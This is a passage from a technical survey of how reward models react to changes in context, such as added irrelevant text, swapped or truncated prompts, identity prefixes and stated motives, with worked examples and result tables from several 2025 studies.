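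Irrelevant text may have a different effect at the start of the input than at the end, which is a reason to vary its position when testing reward models. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added gibberish to moral dilemmas and recorded which people language models favoured. In Llama 3.3 70B, gibberish in either position shifted preferences between rich and poor people, but only gibberish at the start also shifted preferences between men and women. The paper studied choices made by language models, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in reward models.

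A stability test cannot detect a model that ignores context, so each test also needs some edits that reverse people's preference. On these edits, a high flip rate is good. *Using Context Is Not Enough* validates its reversals by confirming that the original history implies a clear preference, then checking the altered history against every user profile consistent with it. The flip rate covers only examples that the model got right before the edit, since a flip from a wrong answer would prove little.

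Only people can confirm that an edit is irrelevant, but most tests use an automatic check instead. Wu and colleagues, for example, delete a random word from the prompt and from each response, and accept the result if its embedding is similar enough to the original's. If a deleted word is "not", the similarity may stay high while the meaning reverses. It is safer to have people label the edited pairs and relabel the unedited ones, because some labels will change even without an edit.

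**Noise.** A language model that samples its answers will change some of them between identical runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by drawing two sets of answers from the runs without added text and measuring how much they appear to differ, then subtract that figure from the result. A scalar reward model doesn't sample, but small numerical differences between computers can still reverse a near-tie. This is usually a minor problem. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on different hardware at higher precision, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.9996 or higher.

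Testing ten insertions on each of 200 prompts produces 2,000 comparisons, but they are not independent, because a pair with a tiny margin may flip under all ten. Evaluators usually account for this with a bootstrap over prompts. They draw 200 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the comparisons for each, recompute the flip rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting flip rates is the interval. Treating every comparison as independent would usually make it too narrow.

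### Auditing existing data

It's also possible to look for spurious sensitivity without editing anything, by checking which features of existing conversations go with high scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF and a small open reward model. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were *target features* that the training was meant to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were *spoiler features* that the model might pick up by accident. They then fitted a regression:

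score = αᵢ + Σ β(feature) × (1 if the text has the feature, 0 if not) + error

αᵢ is a separate constant for each pair. It absorbs everything the two texts share, including the prompt, so each β comes from differences within pairs. Revel and colleagues call β the feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness was 2.09, meaning that a harmless response scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other labels, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, before training on HH-RLHF, the harmlessness imprint was −0.85. Between the earlier version and the later one, the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

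When two features nearly always occur together, a regression can't separate their effects. Revel and colleagues check for this by predicting each feature from all the others, and drop it if the others explain more than 80% of its variation.

That check covers only the features on the list. If harmless responses also tend to be shorter, and length isn't on the list, the harmlessness coefficient includes some of the effect of length. *RATE* gives a reason to take this problem seriously, because across several reward models and datasets, simple comparisons of texts with and without an attribute gave substantially different results from its rewriting method. The labels are also a weakness, because Revel and colleagues found that some of them changed with the language model doing the labelling. The change in the harmlessness coefficient from −0.85 to 2.09 is better evidence than either figure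 alone, because both come from the same texts and labels. It suggests that training on HH-RLHF changed what the model rewards, even if "harmlessness" isn't exactly the right name for it.

*SEAL*'s regression can't assign a coefficient to a feature of the context, such as "the user mentions her job", because both responses in a pair have the same context and αᵢ absorbs its effect. An audit of context would have to measure whether mentioning the job changes the reward for something that differs between the responses, such as technical language. Even then, people who mention their jobs may ask harder questions, and the regression could attribute the effect of the question to the job. Adding the job to a randomly chosen half of a set of otherwise identical questions would separate the two effects.

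After their audit, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The drop is evidence that wording matters, but not evidence about context, because the rewriter changed the responses.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. Reply A gives four steps with a reason for each, and reply B is one sentence. A hypothetical reward model scores both replies under five versions of the context, and a different group of 20 people judges the replies under each version. The model's original scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 across all prompts.

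| Context | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | People who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 17 of 20 |
| Exchange about a football match before the question | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 16 of 20 |
| Made-up words of the same length in the same place | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 17 of 20 |
| The football exchange, quoted after the question | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 17 of 20 |
| System prompt: "Answer in one sentence" | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 3 of 20 |

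1. **Check the human labels.** Another 20 people judge the original version and split 16 to 4, so a difference of one vote is well within the noise. The football exchange and the made-up words count as irrelevant here. The system prompt is relevant, because it reverses the preference.
2. **Separate the shifts.** With football before the question, A falls by 1.2 (0.6 standard deviations) and B by 0.6 (0.3 standard deviations). Both scores fall by at least 0.6, and A's extra 0.6 is the differential shift, which cuts the margin from 0.8 to 0.2. The order survives.
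3. **Compare with the length control.** Made-up words lower both scores by a similar amount and change the margin by only 0.1. Extra length therefore explains little of the 0.6.
4. **Vary the position.** After the question, the football exchange changes the margin by 1.1 and reverses the ranking.
5. **Check the relevant change.** The model prefers B when the system prompt asks for one sentence, as people do, so it isn't ignoring the context.
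6. **Summarise the pair.** Over the three irrelevant edits, the average margin change is (0.6 + 0.1 + 1.1) / 3 = 0.6, or 0.3 standard deviations, and one edit in three causes a flip. With μ set to 1 and margins left in raw units, the context version of *DynaCF*'s score is 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93.

Measuring a flip rate takes many pairs, so the next step is to repeat the test on 300 pairs, each from a different prompt. Suppose adding the football exchange before the question flips the preference in 24 pairs, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11%. Of these, 15 go from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. Agreement with the human labels falls only from 225 pairs (75%) to 219 (73%), which understates the problem because flips in opposite directions partly cancel.

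The made-up words flip 9 pairs, or 3%. The difference between the two flip rates is 5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 8 if six pairs flip under both insertions. That interval excludes zero, so for this model, a conversation about football reverses more rankings than the same number of made-up words.

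## Do reward models take the prompt into account at all?

Reward models do take the prompt into account, since a response's score usually falls sharply when it is paired with a different question. It is less clear how often the prompt affects which of two responses scores higher. Three papers from 2025 concluded that the prompt or conversation has surprisingly little influence, but each measured something different, and some of their results can be explained without assuming that reward models neglect the prompt.

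### A wrong prompt lowers the score

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied prompt substitution to the 1,038 responses in HelpSteer2's validation set, scoring each response under its own prompt and four random ones. They calculated the average fall in score under the random prompts, in standard deviations of the original scores, and the match accuracy, which is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under all four random ones. Guessing would give a match accuracy of 20%.

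They repeated the test with three related prompts per response (same topic, different task), where guessing gives 25%.

| Reward model | Fall, random prompts | Match accuracy, random prompts | Fall, related prompts | Match accuracy, related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 | 94% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama (8B) | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 | 97% |
| DPA (7B) | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 | 96% |
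| URM (8B) | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 | 97% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B) | 2.77 | 99% | 1.75 | 94% |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 | 96% |

A fall of three standard deviations would put an average response below nearly everything else in the set. Tulu 3 reacts much less than the other models, but its match accuracy is still far above chance.

Neither prompt length nor sensitivity to wording explains the drops in score. Random prompts of about the same length as the original lowered scores by the same amount, within 0.03 standard deviations. Paraphrases of the correct prompt changed scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average.

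Each prompt adds an arbitrary offset to its scores, which is a more serious worry. With random prompts, the offset mostly averages out, because every prompt in the set is the right one for some responses and can be a wrong one for others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every response with the same sentence, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Match accuracy dropped to 19–21%, which is chance. The drops in the table's random-prompt column therefore come from the mismatch between prompt and response.

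The related prompts are less clean because they come from a language model rather than the dataset. With the polite sentence, match accuracy was still 43% for DPA and 47% for Skywork-Reward-Llama, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the drop for these two models must come from the prompts themselves.

Training on pairs is enough to produce sensitivity to the prompt, even though the loss never compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its scores fell by 2.0 standard deviations under random prompts, and its match accuracy was 95%.

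Reward models do worse when the wrong prompt is a sub-question, which asks for only part of what the original prompt did. With sub-questions, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations across six of the models, and match accuracy was 69 to 79%. Guessing would give 50% if each response was tested against a single sub-question. When the wrong prompt asked for more than the original, match accuracy was 90 to 95%.

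Some of the misses on sub-questions may be reasonable. Suppose the original prompt asks how electric and petrol cars compare on cost and range, and the sub-question asks only about cost. A full answer to the original also answers the sub-question, but a response that left out range would arguably fit the sub-question better. Without human judgements of these combinations, we can't tell how many of the misses are errors.

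### Both scores can fall while the gap stays put

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, also swapped in random prompts, but they measured the margin, which is the difference in reward between the two responses in a preference pair. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B on pairs from two of its training datasets, calculating each pair's margin under the correct prompt and under random prompts from the same dataset. On their plots, the margins under random prompts stay centred near the original values. They conclude that the margin depends mostly on the responses, and they propose a way to separate the part that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't.

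The scores of two responses can fall sharply while the margin between them stays stable, as long as both fall by about the same amount. This could happen if a reward model scored how good a response looks on its own and then added a bonus for being on topic. Two on-topic responses would get the same bonus, so it would not affect the margin.

A stable margin under a random prompt may not be an error. If the prompt asks about soup and both replies are about tax law, people have little reason to prefer either, though someone forced to choose might still pick the one that is clearer or gets the tax law right. Nobody labelled these mismatched combinations, so the right margin is unknown. A margin that stayed the same under a prompt that reverses people's preference would clearly be an error, but a random prompt will seldom reverse it.

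Two other features of the test limit how far it generalises. The pairs came from QRM's training data, so the model may have learned which response wins in each pair, and would then still favour that response under a different prompt. The average can also hide reversals. A pair with a margin of 0.8 under its own prompt could have a margin of −0.4 under half of the random prompts and 2.0 under the other half, and the average across the random prompts would still be 0.8.

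Other reward models don't seem to keep their margins. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski regressed the score gap between two responses on the gap in their human ratings. A slope of 0.40 means that a rating gap of one standard deviation goes with a score gap of 0.40 standard deviations. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the slope. They calculated it on HelpSteer2 with the correct prompt, with one fixed instruction in place of every prompt, and with the four wrong prompts that share the most vocabulary with the original.

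| Reward model | Correct prompt | Fixed instruction | Similar wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| ArmoRM | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DPA | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The first and last columns show that only Tulu 3 comes close to keeping its original margins. It keeps about 70% of its slope, while the others keep a quarter or less. On the older HelpSteer data, the slope became negative for three of the six models, so the response people had rated higher tended to score lower under a wrong prompt. One plausible reason is that a better response is more specific to its question, so its score falls more when the question changes.

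The slope measures only the part of the margin that follows human ratings. A model could lose that part and still keep large margins for other reasons, such as scoring long answers higher. QRM is also not one of the six models. So the common shift can explain why Mao and colleagues found stable margins in a model whose scores might still fall under a wrong prompt. But it doesn't describe most of the models in the table, because a wrong prompt also changes how their scores for different responses compare.

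### Removing the question from a mathematical solution

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question. Their reward models estimate the probability that a worked solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The training labels are "correct" and "incorrect" rather than human preferences, so the results don't directly measure agreement with people.

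They sampled up to 32 solutions per problem and compared the scores before and after deleting parts of the input. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps, or all of the steps so that only the final answer remained. It also changed the ranking of solutions to the same problem the least.

The deletion made little difference in best-of-n sampling either. Without a reward model, a language model with 7 billion parameters solved an average of 64.4% of problems across four test sets. The table shows the results when a small reward model picked the best of several solutions.

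| Solutions to choose from | Reward model sees the question | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

The reward model added only about two points even with the question, so there was little gain to lose by removing it. The differences on individual test sets are also small. With 16 solutions, removing the question raised accuracy on MATH500 from 85.4% to 86.0%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

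These reward models do take the question into account when it is there, although they can evidently manage without it. Xu and colleagues also gave the models wrong questions. Pairing each solution with another problem's question changed scores more than removing the question did, and replacing the numbers in the correct question with random ones changed them most.

A worked solution usually repeats the important quantities from the question. If one step reads "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 36 eggs", a reader can check the step and guess most of the problem, so deleting the question removes little information. But changing the 12 to a 17 in the question makes the solution wrong, so the score should fall.

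Swapping the whole question moved the scores less than changing the numbers did. This part of the pattern does look like a flaw, because a solution to an entirely different problem is at least as wrong as one with mismatched numbers. The models may be checking whether the numbers agree more than whether the solution addresses the problem. This is tentative, because Xu and colleagues measured the size of each score change and not its direction.

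The finding also doesn't hold for ordinary chat. In the table of slopes above, replacing the prompt with a fixed instruction, which is close to removing it, reduced the models' slopes by between about a quarter and nearly nine tenths. A chat reply may depend more on its question because it repeats less of the question.

### Cutting off the start of the conversation

The best-known figure for how much reward models neglect context comes from Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF and measured how often it agreed with the human labels on held-out pairs. They then deleted more and more of the context, starting with the oldest text, and kept both responses intact.

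| Share of context removed | Agreement with human labels | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 22.0 |
| 50% | 71.9% | 21.9 |
| 90% | 68.5% | 18.5 |
| 97% | 61.8% | 11.8 |

Dou and colleagues take the small loss at 90% as evidence that the model learned a shortcut and judges mainly by the response. They support this with attention maps that show little weight on the context.

But the order of deletion matters a lot, because the latest user message is at the end. In one of their example conversations, which has 99 words, the last message is "Thanks! Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?" That is about a tenth of the conversation, and someone who saw only that message would know what the user wants. In a 300-token conversation, the last 10% is 30 tokens, enough for a short request, and the last 3% is only 9 tokens.

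The results fit this explanation. Removing the first 90% of the context lowers performance by 3.5 points, and removing the next 7% lowers it by another 6.6. The second drop would not be nearly twice the first if the model judged almost entirely by the response.

Dou and colleagues divided longer contexts into ten equal segments and asked GPT-4o whether each one was relevant to judging the responses. The segments it judged relevant were concentrated at the end, although some appeared earlier. Much of the deleted text may therefore have been irrelevant, in which case a correct reward model should keep its ranking.

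Telling neglect from correct behaviour would require showing people the same shortened conversations. If their agreement with the original labels also fell by 3.5 points, the model would be losing about as much as people do, whereas a fall of 15 points would mean the model is missing something that people use. The net loss also understates how many rankings changed, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel.

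The 61.8% that remains after removing 97% of the context shows that the responses alone carry a fair amount of information. This is unsurprising for HH-RLHF. In the harmlessness half, one response may be a polite refusal and the other a set of dangerous instructions, so people could often guess the label without reading the conversation.

Another of Dou and colleagues' examples illustrates neglect better, though it is only one case. A user says early on that they need a laptop for work and browsing the web, and the response recommends three gaming laptops. When the user asked in the latest message for laptops "suitable for everyday office work", the response scored 1.52. When the user asked only for "a few more laptops", the same response scored 2.36. The user's needs were the same, but in the second case they appeared only in the earlier turns. The model may have given the requirement less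 weight in those turns, or it may give any response a higher score when the request is vague. Scoring a second response that recommended office laptops would have distinguished these explanations.

### When the prompt should reverse the preference

Response pairs whose winner depends on the context avoid most of these problems, because the right answer is known and the responses stay the same when the context changes. Dou and colleagues tested their HH-RLHF reward model on Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset by Pitis and colleagues in which each scenario has a counterpart that reverses the preference. When the scenario was replaced with its counterpart, the model switched to the other response in only 19% of cases.

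This is stronger evidence of neglect than the masking experiment, but it concerns one model that had learned only from HH-RLHF. The accuracy figures that Pitis and colleagues reported for other models imply far more switching. Let R be the share of pairs in which a model reverses its preference correctly, and W the share in which it reverses in the wrong direction. In all other pairs it keeps one favourite and is right in exactly one of the two scenarios. If the test includes both scenarios for every pair, then:

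accuracy = R + (1 − R − W) / 2 = 1/2 + (R − W) / 2

UltraRM's accuracy on scenarios was 77.3%, which makes R − W 54.6%, so the model must have reversed its preference correctly in at least 54.6% of pairs. The same calculation gives at least 50% for their Mistral reward model before they retrained it. Dou and colleagues' 19% is therefore not typical of reward models.

Even so, UltraRM's accuracy implies that it failed to reverse its preference correctly in between 23 and 45% of pairs. The figure is 23% if every failure was a reversal in the wrong direction, and 45% if the model preferred the same response both times in every failure. A model that gives the context too little weight is more likely to keep the same preference than to reverse it wrongly, so the true figure is probably nearer 45%.

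## What happens when text is added or earlier turns are removed?

Removing earlier turns changes a reward model's score for the final response several times more than rewording the prompt does. Adding one sentence can change which of two responses the model scores higher. It is hard to say how much of this is error, because the removed turns and some of the added sentences may have been relevant.

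The most direct experiment would be to insert an unrelated earlier turn before a preference pair that people have already labelled, score both responses again, and count how often the reward model's preference reverses. None of the three studies of reward models below does this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed turns, Kumar and colleagues added text to the responses rather than to the conversation, and Zheng and colleagues added a motive that may well be relevant.

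### Removing earlier turns

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied their two history ablations to 163 multi-turn conversations from HelpSteer2. They tested fourteen reward models and three general language models acting as judges. When they kept only the last user message, the score of the final response changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average, depending on the model. When they kept every user message but removed the assistant's earlier replies, it changed by 0.28 to 1.40.

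The table compares these shifts with the effect of rewording the prompt, for the seven reward models that took all three tests.

| Reward model | Only the last user message kept | Earlier assistant turns removed | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM (8B) | 1.08 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama (8B) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| DPA (7B) | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
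| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Removing every message except the last had three to six times the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. The two tests used different prompts, since most of the paraphrased prompts were single-turn, but the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Differences between paraphrases accounted for only 1 to 5% of the variance in the reward models' scores.

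DPA is the exception, because removing less text changed its scores twice as much as removing more. Taking out the assistant's replies leaves consecutive user messages, which may be unlike anything in DPA's training data. DPA also uses its own fixed text format rather than a chat template. Its result of 1.40 may therefore reflect the strange format more than the missing content.

Some of each shift is probably justified. If a user asks for a packing list for a week in Norway, gets one, and then writes "Make it shorter", nobody could grade the reply from the last message alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't ask people to judge the responses under the shortened histories, so their results don't show how much of each shift is justified.

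### From score shifts to flips

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction, but not how many rankings reversed.

For the larger Skywork-Reward-V2 model, 53% of the variance in HelpSteer2 scores is between prompts and 47% is between responses to the same prompt. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two responses to the same prompt differ by about 0.77 standard deviations on average. Keeping only the last message shifted scores by nearly as much, 0.64 standard deviations.

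- If both scores in every pair fell by 0.64, no ranking would change.
- If one score rose by 0.64 and the other fell by 0.64, the margin would change by 1.28. That would reverse most of the pairs in which the change favoured the lower-scoring response.

The same average shift can therefore produce no flips or many. The range is narrower for paraphrases because their average shift is only 0.18. Even if the two scores in a pair moved by that much in opposite directions, the margin would change by only 0.36, so flips would mostly be limited to pairs with close scores.

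Some indirect evidence suggests that part of the shift is common to both responses. When only the last user message remained, the share of score variance that lies between conversations rose for fourteen of the seventeen scorers, including URM, where it rose from 0.45 to 0.71. This share would rise if removing the history moved both responses' scores together, by an amount that varied between conversations. It would also rise if the model could no longer distinguish the two responses, so that the gaps between their scores shrank. In that case the shift would differ between the two responses, and some rankings could have changed.

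For DPA, the share instead fell from 0.82 to 0.60. One explanation is that the earlier turns had been adding their own offset to each conversation's scores, and removing the turns removed that offset.

Dou and colleagues' masking experiment comes closest to testing how removing context affects rankings. Removing the older half of the context barely changed their reward model's agreement with human labels. They used a different model and dataset, but the result is consistent with the idea that removing old turns can change scores a lot without making the rankings less accurate.

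### Longer prompts get lower scores

The length of the context alone can also affect scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the 356 single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set at the median length. All seventeen scorers gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding multi-turn conversations, most of which fall in the longer half, widened the models' gaps to between 0.21 and 0.73, while the human gap was 0.06.

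The strength of the evidence for this varies by model. On the single-turn prompts, ten of the seventeen models had a gap clearly larger than the human gap. Prompt length and the number of turns together explained between 1% and 24% of the variation in a model's average score across prompts.

This comparison doesn't establish that length is the cause, because nobody edited the prompts. People who write long prompts may ask for different things and get different kinds of response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the responses with every prompt replaced by the same short instruction, which should shrink the gap if the long prompts themselves were lowering the scores. The gap shrank for five scorers, including URM, where it fell from 0.39 to 0.11. It grew for the other twelve, including ArmoRM, where it rose from 0.33 to 0.53. So for most of the scorers, at least part of the difference seems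 to come from the responses.

Whatever the cause, this kind of penalty matters mainly when developers filter a mixed pool of data by score. The larger Skywork-Reward-V2 model had a gap of 0.55 with all prompts included. If its scores are normally distributed, keeping the top 30% of the pool would keep about 40% of the responses to shorter prompts and 20% of the responses to longer ones. With a gap of 0.06, as in the human ratings, the same filter would keep about 31% and 29%. Filtering by the model's scores would therefore leave far fewer long conversations in the data, although people rated the responses in them about as highly as responses to shorter prompts.

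### One missing marker

Removing the template marker that closes the reply is a small formatting change, but it can do more damage than any of the changes above. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it, several models almost stopped distinguishing the correct prompt from a wrong one. The table shows how far scores fell when a random wrong prompt replaced the correct one.

| Reward model | Fall with the end marker | Fall without it |
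|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 3.64 | 0.68 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | 3.60 | 2.22 |
| URM | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B) | 2.77 | 0.10 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 0.52 |

DPA is missing because its format has no end marker. An evaluator who left out the marker by accident would conclude that URM is insensitive to its context, when it is one of the more sensitive models. An evaluator can make the same mistake when removing earlier turns, because the conversation then has to be rebuilt from its parts.

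### "I am a woman"

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a statement of identity changes a reward model's preferences. They used five prefixes: "I am a woman", "I am a man", "I am black", "I am white" and "I am hispanic". They compared each prefix with the others in its group and with no prefix.

Kumar and colleagues put the prefix at the start of a response and left the preceding conversation unchanged. To a reader, the person or chatbot answering would seem to be describing themselves. They acknowledge that real preference data doesn't look like this, and meant the prefixes as a controlled stand-in for identity information that might appear in an earlier turn, a system prompt or a user profile. But both responses would share information in any of those places, whereas the prefixes can differ between responses.

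They defined two measures. Let M(q, a₁, a₂) be 1 if the model prefers response a₁ to response a₂ for the query q, and 0 otherwise.

**Auto-influence** compares a response with itself. The same response a appears twice, once with prefix p₁ and once with prefix p₂:

winrate(p₁, p₂) = average of M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a)

winrate deviation = winrate(p₁, p₂) − 0.5

Since the two versions are otherwise identical, a model that ignored the prefixes should pick each about half the time.

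**Cross-influence** uses real preference pairs, in which people preferred A to B:

accuracy(p₁, p₂) = average of M(q, p₁ + A, p₂ + B)

accuracy deviation = accuracy(p₁, p₂) − accuracy(no prefix, no prefix)

The main case was a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on SHP's legal advice section, where the labels come from Reddit upvotes. Without prefixes, it agreed with 79.05% of the labels. The table shows each prefix's effect when the alternative was no prefix.

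| Prefix | Wins against the same response without it | Agreement, prefix on the worse response only | Agreement, prefix on the better response only | Agreement, prefix on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 98.8% | −18.0 points | +9.0 | −0.1 |
| Man | 93.0% | −3.7 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| Black | 99.4% | −15.2 | +8.0 | −0.4 |
| Hispanic | 94.7% | −11.6 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| White | 90.6% | −4.7 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

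A high winrate shows that a prefix helps consistently, not that it helps much. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference decides the result. "I am a man" wins 93.0% of these comparisons, but adding it to the worse response lowers agreement by only 3.7 points.

Cross-influence is more informative because the prefix has to outweigh a real difference between the responses. With "I am a woman" on the worse response, agreement fell from about 79% to 61%, so the prefix reversed at least 23% of the rankings that the model had originally got right. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model relies disproportionately on the prefix instead of the content. That seems fair, since a bare statement of gender shouldn't reverse so many rankings. But the content still decided most pairs, since the model agreed with the labels 61% of the time even when the prefix favored the worse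 response.

The last column, where both responses carried the same prefix, comes closest to ordinary conversation context. If a user says "I am a woman" early in a chat, that statement applies equally to both candidate replies. With the shared prefix, agreement changed by less than half a point in every case. This is consistent with the prefix raising both responses' scores by similar amounts, but preferences flipping in opposite directions could also leave agreement nearly unchanged. The effect might also differ if the statement came from the user. The 18-point drop should therefore not be taken as an estimate of what happens when a user mentions her gender.

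The model preferred each of the five prefixes to no prefix at least 90% of the time, so much of the effect may come from opening with any personal statement. Reddit users who give advice often say who they are first, and an opening such as "I am a paralegal" may be associated with upvotes. The experiment had no neutral prefix, such as "I am a person", to show how much of the effect remains without a specific identity. The identity does matter to some extent, since the model preferred the "woman" version of a response to the "man" version about 90% of the time. Agreement fell by 9.2 points with "man" on the better response and "woman" on the worse one, and rose by 5.8 points with the prefixes the other way round.

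### Other models and other data

Kumar and colleagues repeated the legal advice test with seven pretrained models, from the 350-million-parameter OPT to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and all had strong winrate deviations. For the gender prefixes, the average change in agreement ranged from 4.2 points for OPT to 13.9 points for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. These averages include the cases where both responses have the same prefix or none, so they are much smaller than the worst individual results. For example, the average for Llama 2 7B is 5.3 points, despite its drop of 18 points.

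Their results don't really support their suggestion that larger models resist the bias better. Llama 2 13B had lower winrate deviations than Llama 2 7B, but its agreement changed slightly more, by 5.8 points against 5.3 for gender and 7.7 against 5.4 for race. OPT, the smallest model, had the smallest changes in agreement, though it was also the least accurate to begin with, at 70.6%.

The training data seems to matter more than the model. Across four sections of SHP, reward models consistently preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man", and either to no prefix. The order for race was noisier but tended to be Black, Hispanic, white, then no prefix. Kumar and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of many well-documented biases. Even in the section on human resources questions, where the effects were generally smaller, one combination of gender prefixes lowered agreement to 47.1%, which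 is worse than guessing.

The pattern was different on HH-RLHF, where the responses come from a chatbot. The models preferred no prefix to either gender prefix, which is reasonable because it is strange for a chatbot to say "I am a man". The results for racial prefixes were noisy, although the models tended to prefer "white" to "Black". Prefixes still changed agreement by around ten points on average across the full dataset, but by much less in its harmlessness half.

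Kumar and colleagues tested whether the preferences existed before reward training by having the base language models choose between the responses. Each model had different preferences. Flan-T5, for instance, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon preferred the reverse. After training on SHP, their preferences became similar. This is good evidence that the shared preferences came from the preference data or the training on it, rather than from the base models.

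### Training on random prefixes

Kumar and colleagues also tried a remedy. They made three extra versions of every training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes to the two responses, and kept the original label. A prefix then appears on the preferred response about as often as on the other, so using it to predict the label no longer lowers the training loss.

The method worked for Llama 2 7B, the only model it was tried on. The prefixes affected agreement much less, and agreement without prefixes stayed close to that of the ordinary reward model. A model trained on racial prefixes was also less affected by gender prefixes than an untreated one, though more affected than a model trained on gender prefixes.

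However, the treated model now favoured responses with no prefix over responses with one, while its preferences between different prefixes were close to zero. Kumar and colleagues see this as the model learning to tell necessary information from padding. They may be right, since a person choosing between two otherwise identical answers might also prefer the one without the pointless sentence. But they didn't ask people which they preferred, and some readers in SHP may have liked the personal touch.

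Keeping the label also assumes that the prefix never affects which response people prefer. That assumption is reasonable for most legal questions. But if somebody asks what it's like to be the only woman on a building site, readers may well give more weight to an answer from a woman who has done it, and this training would teach the model to ignore that information about the writer.

### Adding a motive

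Zheng and colleagues changed the context and kept the responses fixed, which makes their experiment a cleaner test of how context affects rankings. They tested five reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge. Each scored the same five responses to a request in three versions: with no stated motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one. The responses were:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
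- a refusal that offers something related
- partial compliance, which gives general information without details anyone could act on
- full compliance

On 45 requests that look harmless on their own, most of the models favoured full or partial compliance when the stated motive was benign, and flat or explained refusals when it was malicious. Both motives add a sentence or so of text, so added length alone can't explain the reversal. Nor can a shift common to all the scores, because the responses being compared were the same. The history ablations could not show reversals of this kind.

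Whether they are errors depends on whose preferences count, since participants in the user study still liked full compliance best when their motive was malicious, though the motive mattered to them at least a little. Adding the coefficients in the published regression gives the gap between full compliance and a flat refusal on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Gap with a benign motive | Gap with a malicious motive |
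|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Ethical appropriateness | 3.1 points | 1.7 points |

People's judgements moved in the same direction as the reward models' scores, but not far enough to rank refusal first. The gap in ethical appropriateness shrank by almost half. A reward model that matched these participants' judgements would narrow its margin when the motive was malicious but keep the same ranking.

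The reward models' rankings also differed. Zheng and colleagues used 440 requests from CASE-Bench, which look harmful until context makes them acceptable. QRM-Gemma and an older Tulu model ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. The same sentence of context can therefore reverse one model's ranking without changing another's.

On both sets of requests, the models often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, although people found it the least objectionable. This mismatch appeared with every motive and also when no motive was given, so context doesn't cause it.

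### Evidence from moral choices

Language models that make choices themselves are also sensitive to added sentences. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, but the study design is useful. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* covers five families of language model. In one task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The researchers added a sentence in favour of one group, then the same sentence in favour of the other, and compared the model's choices in each case with its choices when neither sentence was added.

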